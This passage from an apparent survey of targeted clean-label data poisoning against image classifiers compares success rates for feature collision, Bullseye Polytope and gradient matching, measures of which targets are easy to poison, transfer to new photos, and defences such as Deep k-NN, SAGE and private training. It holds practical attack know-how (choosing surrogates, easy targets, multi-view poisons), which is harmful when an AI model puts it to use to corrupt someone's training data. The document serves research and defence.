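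Bullseye's success on TinyImageNet therefore seems real, although its lead over other attacks does not. The attack most likely succeeds because these networks learn the task less well. The benchmark's VGG16 classifies only 59% of test pictures correctly, and many targets may lie so close to a decision boundary that even badly placed poisons can make the network misclassify them.

### Why gradient matching has so many success rates

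Different papers report success rates of 90%, about 79%, 45% and 26% for gradient matching, all on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. The table lists these results with three other measurements.

| Source | Success rate | ε | Victim's network | Training epochs | Averaged over | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 90% | 16 | ResNet-18 | 40 | 10 targets, 8 networks each | network design |
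| Xu and colleagues | 79% | not stated | ResNet-18 | 40 | 900 attacks on airplanes, 8 networks each | design, training routine and clean data |
| He and colleagues | 73% | 16 | ResNet-18 | 160 | 50 repetitions | network design |
| Han and colleagues | 95% | 16 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 20 attacks | design and training routine |
| Han and colleagues | 75% | 8 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 20 attacks | design and training routine |
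| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45% | 8 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 100 attacks | network design |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 26% | 8 | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | 200 | 100 attacks, three designs | one of the three designs |

The perturbation bound (ε) explains much of the gap between 90% and 45%. In tests by He and colleagues, halving the bound from 16 to 8 roughly halved the success rate, and at 4 it was 10%. The bound mattered more than the number of poisons, because altering a fifth as many pictures at ε = 16 still gave a 63% success rate.

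Gradient matching's benchmark success rate is 45% on ResNet-18 but averages 26% across three networks, because it is 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same test themselves, they got 45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. They then made poisons on six surrogates, two of each design, and the rates rose to 49%, 38% and 35%. The jump on VGG11 shows how much a suitable surrogate helps, but the attacker has to know or guess that the victim might use VGG11.

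Training length, which He and colleagues blame for their lower success rate at ε = 16, is a less convincing explanation. Han and colleagues trained for even longer and still succeeded in 95% of attacks. At ε = 8, they succeeded in 75%, compared with 45% in the benchmark, although they followed its protocol. With 20 trials the standard error is about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Some difference in how the teams made the poisons or trained the victims may be responsible, but the papers do not identify one.

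The 79% is harder to compare with other results because Xu and colleagues do not state their bound. They also used only airplanes as targets and tried to get each one classified as every other class in turn. An average over such attempts can include targets that the clean network already misclassifies as the desired class. In a larger experiment that deliberately included many hard-to-classify pictures, Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among 9,000 and removed them before comparing classes.

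Anyone quoting a success rate for gradient matching should therefore at least give the perturbation bound and say whether the attacker knew the victim's network design. For an attacker who is limited to ε = 8 and guesses the design wrong, the benchmark's 25% and 8% success rates are more relevant than its average.

### Newer networks

Most of these results come from VGG and ResNet networks, whose designs date from 2014 and 2015. Xu et al. and Han et al. still used them in their 2026 experiments. Few tests of single-image poisoning use newer designs, and the main tests that do date from 2023 and 2024.

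He and colleagues made gradient-matching poisons using a ResNet-18 and tested them on a pre-trained vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to learn how they relate. At ε = 16, the attack succeeded in 36% of attempts, slightly less often than on VGG11 (43%) and much less often than on MobileNetV2 (69%).

Chen and colleagues used VGG11 as the surrogate because poisons made with it transferred best to other networks. Ordinary gradient matching succeeded in 51% of cases against LeViT-384, which combines convolutions with attention, and their improved version succeeded in 61%. The attack succeeded in 41% of cases against the larger Swin V2 transformer. The targets were photographs of one car from many angles, so these rates are not directly comparable with the single-image results. An attacker can therefore poison an attention-based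 network without using one as a surrogate.

All of these victims were learning to classify small CIFAR-10 pictures. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a clean-label backdoor under more current conditions. Its victims fine-tuned all layers of three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-T), using higher-resolution pictures from 100 classes. The backdoor worked on 79% to 85% of test pictures. But a backdoor attacker also alters the test picture, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an unaltered target would be misclassified.

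None of these studies tests single-image poisoning on a classifier that adds a final layer to a large, frozen, publicly available image encoder. An attacker could download the encoder and would then know the victim's extractor exactly, as in the benchmark tests where Bullseye reached 85% and 100%. But such encoders are trained on far more data than the benchmark's extractors and may separate the classes much better, which could make the attack harder. It is unclear which of these effects matters more.

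## Which target images are easy to poison, and whether the effect carries to new photos

A success rate is an average over many target images, and some of them are much easier to poison than others. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 test airplanes that their clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisoned frog images for each. The attack succeeded on 70% of these targets, compared with 53% of 30 randomly chosen airplanes. The standard error of that 17-point gap is about 11 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence that low-confidence images are easier to poison.

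Shafahi and colleagues gave two reasons to expect such a gap. An outlier, a picture far from most training pictures in feature space, has few neighbours, so the decision boundary can move there without misclassifying much else. If a picture is already near the boundary, the boundary only has to move a little. Low confidence mainly identifies pictures near the boundary. Aghakhani and colleagues supported the point about neighbours by tracing most failures of Bullseye Polytope to clean pictures of the target's own class that were close to the target.

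The attacker's choice of wrong label also matters. When Aghakhani and colleagues attacked every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, dog images were misclassified as cats in 31 of 40 trials but as deer in only 7. Each class had only five target images, so these results may not hold for other dog images.

### Accuracy over the whole of training

Xu, Lu and colleagues focused on how targets differ in *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), which they revised in September 2026 as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Their 900 gradient-matching attacks on airplane images had an average success rate of 78.94%, but most attacks were far from that average. In 58.67% of the attacks, all eight networks trained on the poisons assigned the target to the attacker's chosen class. In 17.44%, at most three of the eight did.

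To predict which targets would resist, Xu and colleagues started from the idea that a picture that is easy to classify should be hard to poison. They measure how easy it is with ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions over many clean training runs and all their epochs:

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{C}{M \times N}.$$

Here M is the number of training runs and N is the number of epochs in each. The network classifies the target once after every epoch, and C is the number of these predictions that match the true label. With 100 runs of 40 epochs each, every target gets 4,000 predictions. If 3,995 of them are correct, the EPA is 3,995/4,000, or 0.9988.

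Xu and colleagues give three pictures of cars as examples. Each success rate covers 72 trials, from nine adversarial classes and eight networks.

| Correct predictions out of 4,000 | EPA | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,995 | 0.9988 | 22% |
| 2,710 | 0.6775 | 90% |
| 110 | 0.0275 | 99% |

The clean networks hardly ever classify the last car correctly, so the attack only determines which wrong label it receives.

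For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 test pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked each of the 1,000 pictures with gradient matching, using nine adversarial classes and eight networks, for a total of 72,000 trials. In every class, the attack succeeded less often on the high-EPA pictures. Among airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% for high-EPA pictures and 93.83% for low-EPA ones.

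Some of the successes in the low-EPA group may have needed no poison. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations, a clean model already gave the target the adversarial class, and Xu and colleagues do not say they excluded these. Even if all 1,135 involved low-EPA pictures, they would make up about a quarter of that group's combinations. Removing a quarter of the airplane trials, all of them successes, would lower the success rate only from 93.83% to about 92%, so these cases do not explain the gap.

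The transfer-learning experiment avoids this problem because Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean training run ended up classifying correctly. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 50% of trials with high-EPA targets and 95% with low-EPA ones. For feature collision, the rates were 1% and 28%. The pattern therefore holds for three attacks that work in quite different ways.

Adding more poisons helps only a little when the target is difficult. In a test with ten high-EPA and ten low-EPA targets, gradient matching succeeded against the difficult, high-EPA pictures in 64% of trials with 500 poisons and 73% with 2,500. Against the low-EPA pictures, it succeeded in 70% of trials with 50 poisons. An attacker who can choose among several targets may gain more from picking an easy one than from planting fifty times as many poisons.

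EPA makes little difference when the class is easy to poison and the budget is large, so a high EPA doesn't mean that a picture is safe. Dogs are easy to poison, and at a budget of 1% the attack succeeded in 96% of trials with high-EPA dogs and 99% with low-EPA dogs. At 0.1% the gap was wider, with rates of 26% and 66%.

### Why final confidence is not enough

Training one clean network and checking its final confidence in the target's true label would take much less compute. Xu and colleagues tried this with airplanes that the attacker wanted classified as birds. They compared high-EPA airplanes with lower-EPA ones for which the final confidence was still above 98%.

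| Targets | Average EPA | Final confidence in "airplane" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9955 | 99.85% | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9249 | 99.99% | 91% |

The network was slightly more confident about the airplanes that were easier to poison. A trained network is almost certain about most pictures, even some that it learned late or that other training runs got wrong. EPA still reflects those earlier mistakes.

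This can be reconciled with the 2018 result. Shafahi and colleagues chose the pictures that a small network classified correctly but with the least confidence. That network classified only 74% of test pictures correctly, so its confidence probably varied much more between pictures. Xu and colleagues also compared only pictures with very high confidence, among which it varies little. Their comparison shows that high confidence is not a reliable sign that a picture is safe, but low confidence may still be a useful warning.

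EPA also combines two kinds of difficulty. A picture has an EPA of 0.5 if every run learns it halfway through training and still recognises it at the end, but also if half of the runs classify it correctly throughout and the other half never do. Xu and colleagues do not test whether these two kinds of picture are equally easy to poison.

### What the choice of wrong label adds

EPA gives a target the same score whichever label the attacker wants, although success can depend heavily on that label. Attacks on horse images, for instance, succeeded in 69% of trials with the hardest label and 87% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that take the attacker's chosen label into account.

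The poisoning distance δ is the size of the smallest single gradient step on a clean network's weights that makes it give the target the adversarial class:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\ \theta_c - \eta\, g) = y_{\text{adv}}\}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta_c),$$

where θ_c are the clean weights. The gradient g is the same target gradient that gradient matching tries to reproduce with the poisons, so δ measures how far the weights have to move in the direction that attack aims for. No poisons are involved in the calculation. A search that repeatedly halves the range of possible step sizes finds δ to within 0.0001.

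Suppose a toy two-class classifier answers "ship" when the score w·f(x) is positive, and the target is a frog image with features (1, 2) and a score of −3. With logistic loss, the gradient for the label "ship" is −0.95 times the features, so a gradient descent step of size η raises the score by 0.95 × 5 × η, or about 4.8η. The score reaches zero at η = 0.63, which is the poisoning distance. Another frog image with a feature vector of the same length and a score of −1 has a poisoning distance of 0.27.

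Their other measure, τ, is a lower bound on the poison budget. It comes from a theorem that three of the researchers published in 2023. Let θ_p be the weights after the step of size δ. If training on clean pictures and poisons is to end at θ_p, the average gradient there has to be zero, so the poisons must cancel the pull of the clean pictures. Since each poison can pull only so hard, this takes a minimum number of them:

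$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\theta_p \cdot g(\mathcal{D}_c)}{W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},\ 0\right\}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the clean pictures D_c push the model away from the new weights. The denominator is the most that one poison can contribute, about 1.1 for ten classes. In the denominator, c is the number of classes and W is Lambert's function, the inverse of x·eˣ.

In the comparison of adversarial classes, the average values of τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, or about 20 to 170 images out of 50,000. These values are well below the usual budget of 1%, so the bound rarely rules out an attack. The bound also applies only to reaching the weights θ_p. Other weights might also misclassify the target and need fewer poisons to reach, so τ is more useful for ranking attacks than as a guaranteed minimum.

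Xu and colleagues tested both measures by comparing the adversarial classes with the highest and lowest success rates for each true class. The class with the higher success rate should have the smaller δ and the smaller τ. Each measure ordered the two classes correctly for eight of the ten true classes. Both failed on horses, where the success rates differed by 18 points. One also failed on cats and the other on dogs, but the researchers point out that the success rates differed only slightly in those cases. The averages are also close together. For airplanes, the average δ was 0.119 for the hardest adversarial class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030.

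These measures are more useful among pictures with similar EPA. When Xu and colleagues ranked the high-EPA pictures by δ or τ and divided them into ten groups, the success rates varied more between groups than when they ranked the pictures by EPA. The same was true of the low-EPA pictures. Both measures are also faster to compute than EPA, which requires many complete training runs. On a trained network, δ takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 picture and τ takes about 30 seconds. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can still compute δ.

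### How far EPA can be trusted

The large gaps come from comparing extremes. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test pictures, and the main experiment used only the top 5% and bottom 5%. When Xu and colleagues picked 200 airplanes at random, the correlation between EPA and success for gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in success and is barely distinguishable from zero with 200 pictures. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%.

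The correlation may be weak partly because many attacks on airplanes always succeed, so a lower EPA cannot raise their success rates. Even so, a defender can learn little from an EPA score about how vulnerable an ordinary airplane picture is to gradient matching. The score is more useful for identifying the few pictures that are unusually easy or hard to poison.

A defender may also not know the true label of a picture that needs protecting. For this case, Xu and colleagues suggest using the share of predictions that go to the label the networks choose most often. Among the 20% of test pictures with the highest scores, that label was correct for 99.55%. However, a picture that the networks consistently misclassify also gets a high score, even though its EPA is close to zero. The correlation with success for gradient matching was −0.095, which could easily be due to chance.

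The link between a target's EPA and attack success held for another network design, VGG-13. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 100% of trials against low-EPA targets, and in 9% or 22% of trials against high-EPA targets, depending on the adversarial class.

It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Xu and colleagues attacked pictures from one class with two attacks and two adversarial classes:

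| Attack and adversarial class | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, class 1 | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| Gradient matching, class 2 | 78% | 94% | 53% |
| Bullseye Polytope, class 1 | 72% | 63% | 34% |
| Bullseye Polytope, class 2 | 59% | 69% | 75% |

In three of the four rows, the low-EPA pictures were the hardest to poison, which is the opposite of what the measure predicts. The groups were probably very small, because all the rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit four targets with eight networks each.

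Xu and colleagues blame underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training pictures per class and the predictions fluctuate during training. The number of classes may also matter. If a network often confuses a picture with one of 199 other classes, that class is unlikely to be the one the attacker wants. A low EPA then shows that the picture is easy to get wrong, but not that it is easy to push towards a particular label. With only nine wrong classes, a picture that is easy to get wrong is more likely to be easy to push towards the attacker's label too.

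Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the highest-EPA targets, because averages over random targets overstate how well an attack works on the hardest ones. The same averages can understate the risk to someone whose own picture is easy to poison. An average of 79%, for example, includes many airplanes for which the attack always worked.

### A mirror image can be enough to break the attack

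An attack that always works on one photo may fail on another photo of the same object. An attacker who wants a classifier to misidentify a particular car usually cannot know which photo of it the classifier will be given. The angle, distance, light and background may all differ from those in the attacker's photo. The same problem arises for anyone who wants to keep a person from being recognised in new photos.

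Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the effect carries to new photos by making poisons for one target image and then showing the trained network a mirrored copy of that image. They used mirrored copies because they could not take new photos of the objects in CIFAR-10. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. The researchers conclude that these attacks threaten systems in the physical world less than earlier work suggested.

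They regard the flipped results as an upper limit on success with heavily changed pictures, but a flip is an odd substitute for a new photograph. The networks in this test had not trained on flipped pictures, so their training did little to make the features of a picture and its mirror image similar. A photo taken from a few degrees to one side might have features closer to the original's. Most real victim networks do train on flipped pictures, and poisons made against them might carry over to mirror images better. The test shows that the original attacks can depend heavily on the exact picture, but its percentages don't indicate how often the attacks would work on new photos.

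### Making poisons from several photos

Aghakhani and colleagues used real photos of the same object from different angles. Their multi-target version of Bullseye Polytope replaces the features of the single target with the average features of N photos, so that for each surrogate the attacker minimises

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(t_n) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j)\Big\|^2,$$

scaled and summed over the surrogates as before. The t_n are the known photos and the p_j are the k poisons. The number of poisons does not have to increase with the number of photos.

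With a linear last layer, the wrong label's lead over the true one at the average of the photos' feature vectors equals the average of its leads on the individual photos. Suppose that lead is 0.9 for a front view of a car and −0.3 for a side view. The average is 0.3, so the poisoning succeeds at the targeted average, but the network still recognises the side view. The method works best when the views lie close together in feature space.

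The photos came from the Multi-View Car dataset, which shows 20 cars rotating through a full circle in steps of three to four degrees. Aghakhani and colleagues shrank them to CIFAR-10 size and kept the 14 cars that the clean networks recognised in over 90% of photos. The networks most often mistook the cars for ships, so the researchers chose "frog" as the adversarial class to avoid benefiting from that confusion. They used five poisons with a perturbation bound of 25.5, chose known photos evenly spaced around the car, and measured success only on the remaining photos.

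In linear transfer learning, poisons made from five photos succeeded on 49.56% of unseen photos, over 16 percentage points more than poisons made from one. When the victim trained all layers, using five photos instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points. With five photos, Convex Polytope's success rate was 14 points lower than Bullseye's, and it took 59 times as long.

Even a single photo therefore gave a success rate of roughly a third on new views, compared with 7% for feature collision on mirror images. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the single-photo result shows that the attack can still work on a new view. Extra photos help because they reduce the angle between an unseen view and the nearest known one. That angle can be as large as 180 degrees with one photo, but is at most 36 degrees with five photos spaced at equal angles.

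### Objects seen from new angles by a network trained from scratch

Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for victims who train from scratch, in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (later retitled *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*). They found that ordinary gradient matching against one view of a car largely fails on unseen angles. Their attacker instead uses ten photos and matches the poisons' gradient to the average of the ten target gradients. The attacker also matches the gradient's length, as in the attack on single images, and retrains the surrogate on the current poisons four times while making them.

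Chen and colleagues argue that a longer poison gradient also helps with photos the attacker has never seen. Suppose two poison gradients point in the same direction and have cosine c with the average target gradient g_t. They prove that a small training step along the longer one lowers the attacker's loss more for every photo whose gradient lies within c‖g_t‖ of g_t. If g_t is (3, 4) and the cosine is 0.96, this distance is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8. An unseen photo with gradient (5, 1) is 3.6 away, so it qualifies. A small step lowers the loss on that photo roughly in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the poison gradient, which is 23 for a poison gradient of (4, 3) and 2.3 for the shorter (0.4, 0.3). The proof covers a single step, so experiments are needed to show whether the advantage lasts through training.

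The main experiment used all 20 cars from the Multi-View Car dataset, each with about 100 photos. The attacker had ten photos of each car and altered 1% of CIFAR-10 with ε = 16, and the researchers tested the victim on the remaining photos. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and trained eight victims per seed. In the table, the victim always has the same network design as the surrogate, and each column corresponds to a different measure of gradient distance that the attacker minimised.

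| Victim | Cosine distance | Squared distance | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| MobileNetV2 | 67% | 68% | 82% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 48% | 17% | 56% |

Clean networks classified the cars as the adversarial class in at most about 1% of cases, so nearly all of these successes are due to the poisons. Matching the gradients' length as well as their direction helped on every victim network, most of all the small one. But the squared distance alone worked well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet, so a small distance between the gradients is not enough to make poisons carry over to new views. Adding the two distances instead of multiplying them worked better on the small network (82%) but worse on the other four victims.

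The poisons made ResNet-18 misclassify one car from most angles but had little effect on other pictures. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 validation set fell from 92.15% to 91.99%, a net loss of about 16 pictures in 10,000. Even if all 16 were cars, they would be under 2% of the 1,000 cars in the set, so the network still recognised almost all the other cars.

The choice of surrogate mattered much more when the attacker did not know the victim's design. Poisons made on ResNet-18 worked on 90% of the unseen photos when the victim was also a ResNet-18, but on only 17% when it was a VGG11 and 10% when it was a LeViT-384. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded at least 61% of the time against each of the four designs that Chen and colleagues tested. Many earlier experiments used ResNet-18 as the surrogate, so their results may understate how well poisons can transfer.

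An attacker with few photos might try to imitate new views by randomly flipping and cropping the ones available. Chen and colleagues tried this with ordinary gradient matching, and the success rate fell. They think this makes the attack optimize for variations that don't occur when a camera moves around a real object. The result is another reason to doubt that a mirrored picture is a good substitute for a new photograph.

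The ImageNet experiment used only five cars, because ImageNet has separate classes for convertibles and sports cars and some cars switch between them as they turn. The attacker altered 0.5% of the pictures with ε = 8. Chen and colleagues also ran one trial on the full ImageNet, with the victim training for twice as many epochs as the surrogate, and the attack succeeded on 99.21% of the unseen photos. This shows that the method can work at that scale, but one trial is not enough to show that the full dataset is easier to poison than the subset, where the average success rate was 56%.

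The car photos vary mostly in angle and moderately in background. To vary the lighting and background more, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from different angles in two places. The attacker had ten photos from each place, and the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining photos. Since the test photos came from the same two places, the experiment does not show whether the poisons would work somewhere new, as they would need to if the attacker's target were an object that moves around.

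Chen and colleagues also extended the attack from one object to a species of bird. They gave the attacker 20 photos of the species and tested the victim on the rest. The birds in those photos vary in appearance more than the views of one car do. On ResNet-18 the attack succeeded for 71% of the test photos, compared with 60% when the attacker matched only the direction of the gradients. The attack on birds was more sensitive to the poison budget than the attack on cars, which still worked reasonably well when the attacker altered only 0.2% of the training set.

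## Defences and what they cost

Developers usually judge a new classifier by its accuracy on test pictures, but this check misses the attack. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 to make ResNet-18 networks misclassify one chosen picture, accuracy on the other test pictures fell only from about 92.2% to 92.1%. In one of their seven comparisons, the poisoned networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. Testing the target image would expose the attack, but the defender doesn't know which picture that is, and the attacker may have the only copy. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, therefore consider early filters impractical if they depend on knowing the target.

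Any workable defence has to protect every possible target at once, which usually means losing training data or accuracy, or using more computing time. The defence may also fail once attackers adapt their poisons to it, and researchers have rarely tested whether it does.

### Deep k-NN

In feature-collision and polytope attacks, a poison's position in feature space can give it away. If the target is an airplane and the poisons are frogs, the poisons end up among airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter on this observation:

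1. Compute the features of every training picture with a trained network.
2. For each picture, find the k other training pictures with the closest features.
3. Discard the picture if some other label is more common among these neighbours than its own.
4. Train on the pictures that remain.

Suppose two poisoned frogs lie next to the target and k is 3. The neighbours of each poison are the other poison and two clean airplanes, so "airplane" wins by two to one and the filter discards both frogs. With k = 1, each poison might have the other as its only neighbour, and both would stay. Poisons can't form a majority once k is more than twice their number. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. If k is much larger, a clean picture's neighbours also include pictures from other classes, and the filter discards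 too many clean pictures.

The filter was tested only on attacks that had succeeded without it. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean pictures, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean pictures. Every attack then failed. In the feature-collision test, however, the filter used features from a network trained only on clean data, which a real victim may not have.

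Bullseye Polytope is harder to filter. Aghakhani and colleagues planted five or ten poisons among 500 pictures and measured how often each attack still succeeded:

| k | Convex Polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex Polytope, 10 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37% | 43% | 51% | 58% |
| 1 | 7% | 21% | 14% | 49% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 13% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0% | 2% | 27% |
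| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

To stop Bullseye with five poisons, the filter removed about 26 pictures, or 5% of the data, to catch the 1% that was poisoned. Its precision was therefore about 20%. With ten poisons and k = 22, it removed 31 pictures, ten of them poisons. In both cases it discarded about 21 clean pictures, or 4.3%, the same share as in the Convex Polytope test by Peri and colleagues. The filter seems to remove the same number of unusual clean pictures whatever the attacker does, so its precision was low mainly because there were few poisons to find.

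Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the Deep k-NN filter. They warn that the filter can also fail if the poisons outnumber the training pictures of the target's true class, or if the target belongs to none of the victim's classes. In a later test, *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) set a budget of 70 poisons, 14% of a 500-picture dataset, while the target's class had only 50 pictures. Of the Bullseye attacks that had worked without a defence, 66% still worked after Deep k-NN filtering.

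### Poisons that do not sit near the target

Gradient matching chooses poisons for their effect on the network's weights, so they don't need to lie near the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features were distributed much like those of clean pictures. They then tested an outlier filter on a dataset containing 2,000 poisons. The filter removed 500 pictures, of which 248 were poisons, so it missed almost 90% of the poisons. Removing 500 pictures of the same class at random would have caught about 200.

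Deep k-NN missed most gradient-matching poisons in two studies. Hong and colleagues tested it against 500 Bullseye poisons and 500 gradient-matching poisons. It removed 431 of the Bullseye poisons but only 31 of the gradient-matching ones, along with 464 clean images. Han and colleagues used it to find between 19 and 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, depending on the perturbation bound.

De Gaspari and colleagues look for traces of the attack throughout the network. Their filter uses the batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks contain at every depth to keep their internal values at a steady scale. For each picture, it records the mean and variance of each channel's values at each of these layers. It then averages these statistics over each class and compares every picture with every class average. If a picture labelled "ship" is closer to the frog average than to the ship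 average, the filter discards it.

The filter is based on the reasoning that a poison can only work if it resembles the target's class at some depth of the network, however the attacker made it. In the paper's plots, most of the poisons that the filter could not tell apart from clean pictures had failed to poison the network anyway. With 70 poisons among 500 pictures, about 4% of the Bullseye and gradient matching attacks that had worked without the filter still worked with it. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 89.6%. The filter worked about as well when the feature extractor had been trained on a different dataset.

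These results apply only to transfer learning with a frozen extractor, because the filter needs a trained network before it can examine images. All the targets were frogs and all the poisons were ships. The attacker knew the victim's extractor and training data, but De Gaspari and colleagues did not test poisons designed to escape the filter.

### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, starts from a small set of pictures that an expert has already checked. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, this set had 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poisons. The filter estimates the chance that any other picture i is a poison from its similarity to these examples:

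$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here g_j is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean example, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of pictures i and j. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar examples. The filter removes every picture with an estimate of at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10, and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both confirmed poisons, 0.7 to the two clean dogs and 0.2 to the other 18 clean examples. Each poison then counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as each clean dog, and the other examples hardly count. The estimate is 0.87, so the filter removes the picture.

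The features come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 to place pictures of the same class close together. Nothing is fitted to the 22 examples, which are far too few to train a classifier on.

In every CIFAR-10 test with feature collision, Bullseye or gradient matching, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, up to 2% of the training set, and 35% to 51% of those removed were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons but still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

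The success rates for gradient matching may overstate how well the filters work. In tests by Han and colleagues, undefended networks reached about 95% accuracy, while networks trained after any of the defences reached only 88% to 91%, even when a filter had removed just 205 of the 50,000 pictures. In one test, Meta-Sift, the filter by Zeng and colleagues, removed only 24 of 500 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. Removing so few pictures can hardly explain the lower accuracy or the lower success rate. Han and colleagues may have trained the defended networks differently, in which case the filters did not cause all of the fall in success. Hong and colleagues report a similar result with Deep k-NN, which removed only 31 gradient-matching poisons. The attack then succeeded in 3% of trials instead of 65%, and accuracy was 6 points lower. The number of poisons found is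 better evidence of how well a filter works, and SAGE found far more than the other filters.

SAGE's main drawback is the work of finding the first two poisons. With 1% of the data poisoned, an expert would have to examine about 200 random pictures to come across two, and would then have to recognise them. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random rather than taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200. They did not test what happens when the expert mistakes a poison for a clean picture.

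SAGE's developers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. They expect such an attacker to have trouble predicting which examples the expert will check, but concede that SAGE might fail if the poisons differed enough from one another.

### Changing how the network trains

A defender can also keep all the pictures and limit how much a few of them affect the network. Random crops and flips do this as a side effect, though attackers can prepare for them.

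Differentially private training was designed to keep a model from revealing whether any one example was in its training data. It limits the length of the gradients and adds random noise to them at every step. The noise can overwhelm the many small updates in the same direction that gradient matching depends on, but it also interferes with ordinary learning, which depends on small updates too. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues could bring the attack's success rate below 15% only by losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

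This is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who knows about it. Geiping and colleagues let the attacker account for the noise level when making the poisons, and the attack became more effective again. They limited the gradient of each batch as a whole, whereas the standard method limits the gradient of each picture, so their results may not apply exactly to the standard method.

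Hong and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16. They trained the victim models from scratch for the gradient-matching attack and used transfer learning for the Bullseye attack.

| Training method | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Bullseye: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 92.3% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Differentially private | 4% | 76.0% | 7% | 93.9% |
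| Adversarial training | 2% | 66.5% | 96% | 90.3% |
| Friendly noise | 8% | 87.6% | 10% | 90.2% |

With 100 targets per attack, the differences between 2%, 4% and 8% could easily be due to chance, but the differences in accuracy are far too large for that. Private training lowers accuracy by 16 points when the victim trains from scratch, but does not measurably lower it in transfer learning.

Liu and colleagues proposed friendly noise in 2022. The defender computes noise that harms the network's accuracy as little as possible, then adds it to the training pictures during training, along with weak random noise. Against gradient matching, this reduced accuracy less than the other two methods did. Hong and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who expected the noise, but they suggest doing so in future work.

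In 2021, Geiping and other researchers adapted adversarial training to poisoning. The defender makes new poisons for every batch and trains the network to classify them correctly. Hong and colleagues call this effective, but worry that the network may learn to resist only the kind of poison it trained on. They therefore tested ordinary adversarial training, so its figures in the table don't show how well the adapted version works.

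Ordinary adversarial training hardly affected Bullseye. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training procedure may not alter them much further. Peri and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks, but accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. In their test, the victim's feature extractor was adversarially trained, while the attacker made the poisons on ordinary networks. This mismatch may explain much of the defence's success.

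### Dropping isolated gradients

During training, EPIC, the defence in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), repeatedly groups the training pictures by their gradients and drops those with no close neighbours. The paper reports a 0% success rate for the Bullseye attack on TinyImageNet, with an accuracy of 57.5%. When Han and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 20 targets, EPIC left Bullseye's success rate unchanged at 30% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%.

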